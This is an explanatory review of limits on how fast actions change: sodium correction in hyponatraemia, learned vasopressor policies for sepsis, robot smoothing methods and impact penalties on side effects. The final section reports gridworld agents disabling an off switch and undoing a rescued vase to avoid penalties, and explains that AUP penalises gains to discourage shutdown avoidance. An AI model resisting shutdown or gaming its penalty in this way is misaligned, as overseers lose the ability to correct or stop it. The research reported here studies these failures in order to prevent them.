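Hyponatraemia is a low concentration of sodium in the blood. A normal level is 135 to 145 mmol/L. Below about 120, patients can have seizures or fall into a coma because water moves into brain cells and makes them swell. The cells limit the swelling by shedding salts and other dissolved substances, which they need time to take back. Reis, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality* that if sodium rises too quickly in a patient whose level has been low for days, water leaves the cells and they shrink. This can cause osmotic demyelination, which is brain damage that may be permanent.

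Patients harmed by too fast a rise in sodium typically improve at first and then deteriorate two to six days after treatment, according to *Treatment Guidelines for Hyponatremia* (Sterns, Rondon-Berrios and colleagues, 2023). A doctor who waited for symptoms before slowing down would be too late, so guidelines set limits in advance. European guidelines allow a rise of 10 mmol/L on the first day and 8 on each later day. A panel of American and Irish experts allows high-risk patients a rise of 8 in any 24 hours. For other patients whose sodium is below 120 mmol/L, it allows 10 to 12 in any 24 hours and 18 in any 48. The word "any" matters because a limit counted by fixed days would permit a rise of 10 late on the first day and another 8 a few hours later.

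Unlike the pump's rate limit, these limits restrict the total rise over a day but not the rise in any single hour. For a patient with severe symptoms, the American and Irish panel recommends a rise of 4 to 6 mmol/L within a few hours, enough to relieve the swelling. That rise uses up most of a high-risk patient's allowance for the day. The limits also apply to the patient's sodium, whereas a rate limiter applies to the treatment. When the cause of the problem resolves, the kidneys may suddenly excrete a large volume of dilute urine, and sodium can climb by more than 2 mmol/L an hour. At that pace it passes an 8 mmol/L limit within four hours, even if nobody adjusts the saline pump. So doctors have to measure sodium often, and they can give desmopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

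The original evidence for the limits came from small groups of patients. Sterns and colleagues describe a 1987 review of hospital charts that included patients with sodium at or below 105. Demyelination occurred in four of the seven whose sodium rose by more than 12 in a day, and in none of the six whose sodium rose by less than 10. In a later survey of kidney specialists, 14 of 28 patients with long-standing low sodium had neurological complications after a rise of more than 12 in a day. There were no complications among the 18 patients whose sodium had fallen only recently, however fast it rose, presumably because their brain cells hadn't yet adapted to the low level.

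Much larger studies have since linked slow correction to more deaths. *Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (Ayus, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 cohorts with 11,811 patients. Compared with rapid correction, slow correction was associated with 32 more in-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients, and very slow correction (below about 4 to 6 mmol/L a day) with 221 more. Kaiser Permanente's *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes* describes the largest single study, of 13,988 patients, led by the emergency physician Dustin Mark. The study measured death within 90 days or a delayed neurological problem, so it counted harm from correcting too fast as well as too slowly. After adjustment for other factors, this outcome was 5.6 percentage points less common when sodium rose by 8 to 12 mmol/L a day than when it rose more slowly, and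 9.0 points less common when it rose by more than 12, according to Medical Dialogues' *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia*.

Doctors did not randomly assign these patients to a correction speed. *Hyponatremia, Observational Studies, and Changing Practice* (Cifu, 2026) suggests that the studies may be comparing patients whose sodium corrects quickly on its own with patients whose sodium doesn't. A reversible cause, such as a drug the patient can stop taking, allows sodium to recover fast and also makes survival likely. Advanced cancer slows sodium recovery and makes survival less likely. A dosing policy learned from the same hospital records would be subject to the same confounding.

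Nagase, Imaizumi and colleagues (2026), in *Key predictors of mortality in profound hyponatremia beyond the correction rate*, examined correction speed and mortality in 546 patients at a Japanese hospital, of whom 99 died there. Slow correction was again associated with more deaths. But in the best of their machine-learning models, the correction rate ranked only 14th among 59 predictors, behind signs of serious illness such as low albumin and metastatic cancer. The deaths came a median of 18 days after diagnosis, when sodium had usually recovered to near normal, and low sodium wasn't recorded as the primary cause of any of them. Nearly half of those who died were receiving comfort-focused care. The recorded causes of death are more persuasive than the ranking, because a low rank in a predictive model doesn't show that correction speed has no effect. The study also left out patients who died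 within a day, when brain swelling might have killed them.

*A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients* (Refardt, Potasso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. The trial randomly assigned 2,173 patients to routine care or to a programme that treated low sodium more actively. Sodium returned to normal in 60% of patients in the programme and 46% of those in routine care, but the rates of death or readmission within 30 days were similar, at 20.5% and 21.8%. When Refardt and colleagues ignored the assignment and compared patients by their sodium at discharge, those with normal levels had 26% lower odds of death or readmission. An observational study would have produced only this second comparison. The trial doesn't settle how fast sodium should be raised, because it tested how actively to treat, and only 6% of its patients had sodium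 below 120.

If even a fortieth of the association were causal, faster correction would prevent more harm than it caused in an average patient. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients that NEJM Journal Watch summarises, seven developed demyelination. Six of the seven were among the roughly half of patients whose sodium rose by more than 8 in a day, which works out to about 1.3 extra cases per 1,000 patients. Mark's 5.6-point difference is 56 events per 1,000, and a fortieth of that is 1.4. The harm and benefit are much closer for the patients the limits were written to protect. Sterns and colleagues note that in another large study, 2.6% of patients with sodium below 110 had documented demyelination, or 26 per 1,000, and they argue that brain scans miss many cases.

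These rates come from different populations, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a single limit for everyone is hard to defend. A limit of 8 per day seems sensible for a malnourished patient who has been at 104 for a week. The case for applying the same limit to a patient at 119 is weak, and Sterns and colleagues themselves consider a first-day rise of 8 to 12 unlikely to harm patients without major risk factors. A trial that assigned severely affected patients to different speeds could settle much of the remaining dispute.

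### Why the limits are often asymmetric

Doctors raise lamotrigine over weeks but stop it at once if a serious rash appears. Opioids require caution when the dose is lowered as well as when it is raised. PSNet's *Association of dose tapering with overdose or mental health crisis* (2021) notes that sudden discontinuation has been linked to patient harm. The safe speed seems to depend on the state to which the body has adapted, since changes away from that state need to be slow and changes back to it can often be fast.

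Sodium must also be raised slowly in a patient who has been low for days, because the brain has adapted to the low level. If it rises too far, doctors can lower it again quickly. In animals, lowering it immediately after a rapid rise prevented demyelination, and Sterns and colleagues report that human cases suggest this is well tolerated. If sodium fell only a few hours ago, the brain is still adapted to the normal level, so a fast rise is safe.

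However, the direction in which it is safe to change a dose quickly can change as the patient's body adapts. A patient who has just started an opioid can stop it abruptly, but can't do so safely after a year of daily use. After a long taper, the patient has lost tolerance, and going straight back to the old dose can kill. Someone who has taken lamotrigine for epilepsy for years may have seizures if it is stopped abruptly, so a doctor who sees a rash has to weigh the danger of the rash against the risk of seizures. An asymmetric limit with fixed settings could therefore be right in the first week of treatment and wrong in the tenth. To choose the right setting, a controller would have to record how long the patient had been at each dose, but the pump's limiter stores only the last dose.

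## Do learned policies become safer when their actions change less?

Learned policies often change their actions more abruptly than people do. Researchers in medicine and robotics have trained policies to change their actions more gradually, and have mostly judged them by how smooth the actions become and how much reward the policy still earns. Neither is a count of injuries, crashes or falls. Smoothness is most closely tied to safety in sepsis treatment, where an abrupt change of dose is itself a hazard.

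Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new dose takes effect almost at once. Cutting the dose sharply can make blood pressure collapse, and raising it sharply can push blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore adjust the dose gradually.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked whether a learned policy does the same. They adapted a published method, trained it on the hospital records of 20,938 American patients and tested it on another 2,160. At each step, the policy picks one of five amounts of fluid and one of five vasopressor doses. It earns 15 points if the patient is alive 90 days later and loses 15 if not. It also gets smaller rewards during treatment when organ function and blood lactate improve.

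The five vasopressor doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The largest possible change in one step is 0.786, from zero to the top dose or back. Doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high.

| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a one-step change of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
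| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy differs from the first in two ways. Jia and colleagues added the change in dose since the previous step to the policy's inputs, so that it could take account of how far a recommendation departs from the last dose. They also added a penalty to the training loss:

λ·max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0),

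where ΔV is the recommended dose minus the previous one and λ sets the penalty's weight.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty applies only to the largest jump. A policy could therefore go from no drug to the smallest dose (0.04) and then to the top dose (0.786) without incurring a penalty or adding to the count in the table, because the second step is a change of only 0.746. The improvement probably extends beyond the one penalized jump, though, because Jia and colleagues also plotted every patient's largest change and found the modified recommendations much smoother overall.

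It is also unclear how the penalty affects training. A network learns from how the loss changes when its weights are adjusted slightly. Such a small adjustment almost never changes which of the five doses the policy ranks first, so it almost never changes the penalty as the formula defines it. The paper reports only the combined effect of the penalty and the added input, and the input may account for much of that effect.

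This is a soft limit, and 170 patients still had the largest jump. A hard limit would stop the policy from choosing any dose too far from the last one, so no patient could have that jump. But the gap between the top two doses is 0.516, so any limit tighter than that would put the top dose out of reach. A useful hard limit would need more dose levels.

The counts also come from replaying recorded patients, so the policy's input at each step is the condition that resulted from the clinicians' doses, not from its own. If a patient had actually received 0.786, the next blood pressure reading would have been different, and perhaps the next recommendation too. The figures of 35% and 7.87% therefore measure how erratic the recommendations are on old records, not how many treated patients would experience a jump.

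### Why the records can't show fewer deaths

Jia and colleagues used the records to model how patients respond to treatment, then estimated each policy's value as the reward it would earn in that model. The modified policy keeps only about a quarter of the learned policy's estimated advantage over clinicians. If these estimates are accurate, avoiding sudden changes removes most of the benefit.

However, no patient received either policy's treatment. A model built from records is least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and a policy trained to maximise reward tends to choose treatments that look better in the data than they are. Clinicians made the largest jump in only 57 of the test patients, so there is little evidence about what such jumps do. Some of the modified policy's apparent loss of value may therefore come from an overestimate of the original policy's value.

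The paper also plots mortality against the difference between the policy's dose and the dose the patient got. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that the policy is effective. But this was true of both the original and the modified policy, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A simpler explanation for the low mortality is that a mildly ill patient needs no vasopressor, so the doctor and the policy both choose zero, and the patient survives. The same kind of confounding affects the studies of low sodium.

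Jia and colleagues considered a test on real patients infeasible for ethical, legal and safety reasons. Few studies in the field have run such a test. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from records. Three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

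### A safety case for the sepsis policy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The National Health Service in England requires one for health IT systems. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) drafted one for the modified policy.

In this workflow, a doctor first writes down a dose, then sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drug. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Asking for the doctor's choice before showing the recommendation lets researchers measure how much the policy sways doctors, including through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

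Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then listed what could go wrong. They found 19 possible causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Five concern the design of the policy, such as missing inputs or a poor loss function. Six arise at the bedside, including a kinked line, a failed pump and a syringe that contains only saline because someone forgot to add the drug. Limiting the policy's recommendations would prevent none of those six. A rate limiter inside the pump would catch a nurse's abrupt adjustment, but not a kinked line.

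Jia and colleagues also list delay in giving a vasopressor as a hazard. Tighter rate limits make that hazard worse, so an argument that covers only sudden changes is incomplete. Jia and colleagues do not develop the argument for the other vasopressor hazards or for fluids.

The safety case's main requirement is that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit. It concludes that the modified policy meets this requirement. The later paper counts 170 patients affected by large changes under the modified policy and 60 under clinicians, so a regulator could reasonably disagree. The safety case is most useful for showing where a limit on dose changes fits among the other protections, but it contains no evidence that patients would do better.

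### When one step lasts four hours

Some of the clinicians' 57 large changes may have been gradual. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies of learned sepsis treatment. Ten of them, including the one whose method Jia and colleagues adapted, used only four-hour steps. Researchers typically record the highest vasopressor dose in each step as the action, so if a nurse raised the dose from 0 to 0.786 in ten small increments over three hours, the processed record could show a single jump.

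The effect of a limit on dose changes also depends on the length of the step. Suppose the dose can take any value and a patient's dose needs to rise from 0 to 0.786. The table compares a limit of 0.2 per step with a limit of 0.05 per hour.

| Step length | Time to reach 0.786 at 0.2 per step | Largest jump at 0.05 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 0.05 |
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 0.2 |
| 8 hours | 32 hours | 0.4 |

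With the hourly limit, the climb takes 16 hours whatever the step length, but longer steps subject the patient to larger jumps. A limit that seems cautious per hour allows a jump of 0.4 when steps last eight hours, and because norepinephrine acts within minutes, the whole effect of each jump arrives long before the next step. Limiting each eight-hour step to a jump of 0.05 would make each change gentle, but the climb would then take more than five days. Short steps resolve most of this conflict between gentleness and speed, because small changes can follow one another quickly when a patient is deteriorating.

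Using records of 18,377 intensive care stays, Sun and Tang compared policies trained with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and no limit on dose changes. In one of their two training set-ups, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. With one-hour test data, the estimates were 95.8 for one-hour steps, 96.3 for two-hour steps and 93.3 for eight-hour steps, compared with 94.1 for clinicians, where 100 means that every patient survives. The second set-up did not show this pattern.

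These estimates effectively rest on few patients, because the method gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to choose what the policy would have chosen, and few clinicians match the policy over many steps. For the one-hour policy, about 2,750 test stays carried as much information as 48 equally weighted ones. The confidence interval was 93.5 to 97.9, which included the clinicians' figure.

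Frost and colleagues found a more basic problem with long steps, which can reverse the order of events in the data. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin, a median of 14 minutes passed between a high glucose reading and the increase in insulin that followed. Dividing the data into intervals of at least an hour often puts both events in the same interval. Researchers usually match each action with readings from the previous interval to avoid giving the policy information from the future. The processed record then shows insulin rising before glucose. This reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs of events.

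Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients, using a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. Decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Every policy trained on data binned into four-hour intervals did worse than the policy that generated the data. Retrospective evaluation on the binned data had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The predictions were reasonably accurate when the original timing was left intact.

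They acknowledge that the random timing and the simple simulator may have exaggerated the effect. Jia and colleagues studied a different drug and used a different evaluation method, but they drew their estimates from the same kind of processed record, so the values of 10.9 and 8.07 could both be too high.

When decisions come at irregular intervals, the limiter has to recalculate the permitted change at each decision from the time since the last one. For a fast-acting drug, it also needs a separate cap on the size of each change, because a long gap between decisions would otherwise permit a large change.

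### Two kinds of smoothness

A robot's policy often switches rapidly back and forth between actions, which wears out motors, wastes energy and can shake the robot enough to disrupt its task. Long gaps between actions are rarely the problem, because the policy may act 50 times a second.

Researchers distinguish two properties that reduce flicker. Temporal smoothness means that the action changes little between consecutive states:

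‖π(s_(t+1)) − π(s_t)‖ ≤ K,

where π is the policy. Spatial smoothness means that the action would be similar in any nearby state s̃, even one that the robot isn't about to enter:

‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ ≤ K·‖s̃ − s‖.

Ahn and colleagues explain why a real robot needs both. Its sensors add noise, ε, to the true state. If J is the matrix of the policy's sensitivities to its inputs, the action can change no faster than

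‖J·s'‖ + ‖J‖·‖ε'‖,

where the primes mean rates of change. The first term depends on the policy's sensitivity in the direction the robot is actually moving. The second depends on its sensitivity in the worst direction, because noise can point anywhere. In a simulator without noise, only the first term remains, so a policy that looks smooth there may still shake on real hardware.

The best-known early method is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adds two penalties to the training loss, one for changes in action between consecutive states and one for changes in action when a state is randomly disturbed. Later methods mainly changed which states count as similar. L2C2, from 2022, draws similar states from a region scaled to the robot's latest movement. ASAP, the method in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions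 with Predictions from Preceding States*, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. LipsNet++, from 2025, instead filters the policy's inputs by frequency and directly penalises the policy's sensitivity.

ASAP also penalises the second difference of the actions, a_(t+1) − 2a_t + a_(t−1). This is zero when the action rises by the same amount at every step, however large that amount is. The penalty therefore discourages reversals but not a fast, steady climb, which a rate limit would stop.

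CATS, which Ahn and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses only their gradually increasing penalty on differences between consecutive actions, with no spatial penalty. They argue that the temporal penalty also brings some spatial smoothness. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between actions in two such states is at most twice the temporal penalty. This holds because, for a fixed next state, the average squared distance between two randomly drawn actions is twice their variance, and the variance is at most the average squared distance to any fixed point, including the next state's action.

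The proof covers states that share a next state, not states that are close together, but Ahn and colleagues assume that these are usually the same. In their experiments, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except in one version of a simulated moon landing.

### Does smoother mean worse at the task?

To measure oscillation, researchers usually split the action signal into frequencies, multiply each frequency by its strength and average the results. A lower oscillation score means smoother actions. Ahn and colleagues compared methods on simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. They trained each with PPO and with SAC, another common learning algorithm. Each cell below gives the return, then the oscillation score.

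| Method | Ant, PPO | Hopper, PPO | Ant, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1411; 1.464 | 2658; 1.162 | 3656; 2.286 |
| CAPS | 1873; 1.222 | 2440; 0.471 | 3482; 2.264 |
| L2C2 | 1262; 1.515 | 2704; 1.502 | 2927; 2.276 |
| ASAP | 2807; 1.111 | 2780; 0.441 | 3588; 1.383 |
| LipsNet++ | 2297; 0.266 | 1878; 0.543 | 4283; 2.264 |
| CATS | 2973; 0.127 | 3002; 0.222 | 4251; 0.557 |

On Ant with PPO, CATS cut the oscillation score by 91% and more than doubled the return. But the PPO baseline was weak. SAC without smoothing reached a return of 3656 on the same robot, so part of the gain may have come from improving a training run that was going badly. With SAC, CATS still oscillated far less than the baseline, but its return was only slightly higher, and the confidence intervals overlap.

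Other smoothing methods sometimes lowered return. LipsNet++ halved oscillation on Hopper but reduced return by 29%. L2C2 with SAC reduced return on Ant by a fifth and made the actions hardly any smoother. The comparison probably favors CATS a little, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for it but took the other methods' settings from the ASAP study.

The timing of the penalty also matters. When Ahn and colleagues applied the full penalty from the start of training on Ant with SAC, the score fell to 0.290, lower than with CATS, but the return dropped to 2572. A policy penalized strongly from the start may never discover the fast movements that earn the most reward.

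Putting the penalty in the reward instead can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. This may be because such a penalty depends on the previous action. If the policy's input doesn't include that action, the penalty looks like random noise, and the policy has little else to learn from when other rewards are rare.

None of these methods sets a hard limit on how fast actions change, as a test with noisy inputs shows. Ahn and colleagues added noise to the inputs of the CATS policy for Hopper trained with SAC. At the highest noise level, the policy's oscillation score rose from 0.259 to 1.429, close to the unsmoothed policy's score of 1.507 without noise. This was still better than the unsmoothed policy's score of 2.501 under the same noise.

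They also tested the policies on a real robot arm, which had to reach 36 target positions and stay there for a second.

| Method | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without smoothing | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 6.104 |
| CAPS | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.081 |
| CATS | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0.105 |

Smoothing clearly helped the arm stay near its target, but a smooth action can still take the arm to the wrong place. CAPS, the smoothest method, never stayed within 5 centimetres of a target for the full second, although it had done so almost every time in simulation. Ahn and colleagues made the unsmoothed policy safe to run by scaling down the commanded positions and making the arm's joints yield to contact. They did the same for the other two methods, so they didn't rely on smoothness to keep the arm safe.

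Returns and oscillation scores don't measure how often something went wrong. In the Hopper task, a fall lowers the return by ending the run, but hopping slowly also lowers it. The oscillation score is an average over a whole run, so it doesn't show the largest single change in action, which a rate limit caps.

### A less sensitive policy can make a stiffer robot

A Lipschitz-constrained policy satisfies the spatial condition with a single constant K for all pairs of inputs. Training usually enforces this by penalizing the policy's sensitivity to its inputs. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) tested this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot.

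In simulated walking with K = 2, the actions jittered 15% less than without the constraint and the robot used about a third less energy, but the movement of its joints became slightly more jittery. He and Nakamura also report that K = 2 was close to the minimum, since lowering it further made the robot unstable. A walking humanoid has to react sharply to keep its balance, like the unstable aircraft that diverged when its elevator moved too slowly.

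Their more surprising point concerns contact with people and objects. The policy sets a target position for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it with a strength K_p. Suppose someone pushes a joint by a small amount δq. The policy notices and moves the target by αJ·δq, where J is its sensitivity to the joint's position and α is a fixed scale. The torque resisting the push is then

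K_p·(1 − αJ)·δq.

If J is positive, the target moves with the push and the joint gives way, but if J is zero, the push doesn't change the target and the joint resists with the controller's full stiffness, K_p. Making the policy less sensitive can therefore make the robot harder to push, and no value of K guarantees a stiffness below K_p. A person in the way of a robot arm may be safer if the policy changes its action more.

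He and Nakamura instead constrain stiffness itself. When they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied by a rope to the real robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the unconstrained policy. This limit is soft too. In simulation, they set the hand's maximum stiffness to 200 newtons per metre, but the measured stiffness was about 400 when they pulled on the hand with a force of 40 newtons.

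### Limiting action changes in learned flight control

In the robot methods, the designer chooses a penalty weight by trial and error, and the weight has no direct connection to what the motors can do. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) describes a controller that steers an aircraft's angle of attack and keeps learning during flight. Li and van Kampen measure the action increment, the change in action from one step to the next, and derive its permitted size from how fast the actuator can move.

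Training then adjusts the penalty weight automatically, based on how far the observed increments violate the constraint. The technique comes from research on constrained MDPs, which usually keep the expected total of some unwanted quantity below a limit. Li and van Kampen constrained increments rather than a Lipschitz constant because increments take less computation while the aircraft is flying and correspond directly to the actuator's speed. Also to save computation, they left out the spatial penalty of CAPS, which would require generating a batch of disturbed states at every update.

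They also add a low-pass filter, which removes fast variations from the pitch-rate command that one part of the controller sends to another. The filter operates during learning, so the policy can adapt to the delay it causes. They cite earlier work in which filtering a policy after training caused oscillations that didn't die out. Liao and colleagues' two-legged robot likewise scored far better when training accounted for the clipping of its actions.

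In simulation, the controller flew more smoothly, followed its commands more closely and coped better with errors in the aircraft model than it did without these additions. The analysis assumes noise-free measurements of the aircraft's full state, but measurement noise is one of the main causes of jitter in real controllers. The constraint works by shaping the policy, so it can't replace a limiter at the actuator. Early in learning, or after sudden damage to the aircraft, the policy could still request changes that the actuator can't follow.

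### Did smoother robots fall less?

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, come closer to measuring safety. They set out to repair L2C2, which in their tests barely smoothed anything. One of the three faults they found was that it averaged its penalty over all the training examples. An average treats a policy that is slightly rough everywhere much like one that is smooth almost everywhere and occasionally makes a violent change. They replaced the average with

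T·ln Σ_i e^(ℓ_i/T),

where ℓ_i is the penalty for example i and T is the average penalty. Because the exponential grows so quickly, the largest penalties dominate the sum, and training concentrates on the worst cases. This makes the penalty resemble a rate limit more closely, since a rate limit also concerns only the largest changes.

On the simulated Ant, stronger smoothing with the new method lowered the return because the task rewards speed and the smoother robot was slower. The robot could still walk at every setting tested. On Hopper, Swimmer and a double pendulum, the method made the actions smoother in every case and improved the return in all but one.

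Policies trained for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, were each run ten times through a fixed series of commands to move forwards, backwards and sideways and to turn. The smoothed policy followed the commands about as accurately as the unsmoothed one, while using less joint torque and energy and landing more softly. A simplified version of L2C2 that smoothed only weakly ended up worse on nearly every measure as training continued, so a little smoothing isn't necessarily a safe compromise.

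The most relevant result came from a harder test, where Kobayashi and Yamanaka removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot lost its balance and fell with the unsmoothed policy but stayed upright with the smoothed one. The unsmoothed policy had already trained with the manufacturer's standard reward terms for smooth motion, but these didn't prevent the fall.

This is a safety outcome on a real robot, but Kobayashi and Yamanaka demonstrate it in a video and don't report how often the robot fell under either policy. The test also used sudden changes of command, where an overreaction is the most likely cause of a fall. After a hard shove, a robot may need to take a large, fast step to stay upright, and the same smoothing could make that step too slow.

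## How do penalties on side effects compare with rate limits?

Rate limits and smoothness penalties apply to an agent's own actions, not to what those actions do to the rest of the world. A robot can cross a room slowly and smoothly and still knock over a vase, and if it is rewarded only for reaching the other side, it has no reason to avoid the vase. Researchers call this the side effects problem. A designer could penalize breaking the vase, but would also have to think of everything else in the room.

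An impact penalty is meant to cover the things nobody thought of. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that fits most proposals:

total reward = R(s_t) − λ·d(s_t, b_t),

where R is the task reward, b_t is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s_t deviates from it, and λ is a weight. A designer has to choose all three of b, d and λ.

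### What should the agent's effects be compared with?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but then the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

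The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will drop it. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties, a behavior called offsetting.

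*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step only. An agent that moves a vase is penalized once, at the step when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back.

### Two ways to measure the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

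d = (1/|S|)·Σ_s max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states and R(x; s) is how reachable state s is from state x. In the simplest version, for a world without randomness, R is 1 if the agent can ever get from x to s and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, R also depends on how long it takes to get there.

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

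λ·Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The idea is that an action that disturbs many unrelated goals probably also disturbs the designer's real goal, even if that goal isn't on the list.

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from preventing their own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can get no reward afterwards, so disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

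### A corridor with a crate

An agent is in a corridor of four squares with a wall at each end. The agent stands on square 1, and a crate is on square 2. The agent can push the crate but can't pull it or climb over it. Stepping on a button on square 2 earns 1 point and takes one push. A coin on square 3 is worth 0.2 points, but getting it takes a second push, which permanently jams the crate against the far wall. The designer wants the button pressed and the crate left usable.

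The agent is always to the left of the crate, so there are six possible arrangements (ignoring whether the agent has already used the button and coin). All six are reachable from the start, five after one push, and three after two. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability is (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 for the first push and (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33 for the second. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the starting state, reaches its maximum at the first push and adds nothing for the second.

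For AUP, take three auxiliary goals that pay 1 point per step while the crate is on square 2, 3 or 4 respectively, with a discount factor of 0.9. A goal that is met forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For the first push:

1. If the agent does nothing, the three goals are worth 10, 8.1 and 7.29, which add up to 25.39.
2. If it pushes, they are worth 1, 9 and 8.1. The first goal is lost after the current step, and the other two are one step closer.
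3. The changes are 9, 0.9 and 0.81, which add up to 10.71. Dividing by 25.39 gives 0.42.

The same calculation gives 0.55 for the second push.

Suppose the action is −1 for a move left, 0 for staying put and +1 for a move right, and the rate limit allows it to change by at most 1 per time step.

| Move | Relative reachability | AUP (before weighting) | Change of action | Rate limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
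| First push, from rest | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1 | Allows it |
| Second push, straight after the first | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0 | Allows it |
| Step back, straight after the first push | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | Blocks it |

The push that jams the crate involves no change of action, so no rate limit could prevent it. The limiter does block the harmless step back, making the agent pause first.

An impact penalty is only a soft limit, so whether it deters the second push depends on its weight. If we ignore discounting of the task reward, a relative-reachability agent presses the button and leaves the coin when the weight λ is between 0.6 and 6. Below that range it jams the crate, and above it the agent never moves. For AUP the range is about 0.37 to 2.4. If the coin were worth more than 2 points, no weight on relative reachability would work, because any weight high enough to protect the crate would also deter the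 agent from pressing the button.

### What each method needs to know

An impact penalty requires predicting what each action will do and what would happen without it, while a rate limiter needs only the last action.

A patient with a severe allergy could die from the infusion pump's first dose of 0.05, which the rate limiter permits. An impact penalty could deter that dose, but only if the agent's model predicted the allergy. When a technician flushes the line into a beaker, the pump could safely jump from 0 to 1.0. An accurate impact penalty for that jump would be small, but the rate limiter makes the increase take 100 minutes.

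The predictions can also require a lot of computation. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds. AUP needs far less computation because it learns one value function for each auxiliary goal.

### Results in small gridworlds

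Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in the sushi restaurant, on the vase's conveyor belt and in a room where the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds. But the agents had a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to. The researchers also picked each penalty's weight by how well the agent scored on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which a designer who hasn't foreseen a side effect wouldn't have.

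Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, including one with an off switch. AUP got the best outcome in all five, and relative reachability in three. In the other two, relative reachability disabled the off switch and put the rescued vase back. They attributed these failures to its inaction baseline and to its counting only losses, and expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's choices instead. The comparison is therefore more a test of those two choices than of reachability itself. The AUP agent that passed had a perfect model of the world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

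### SafeLife

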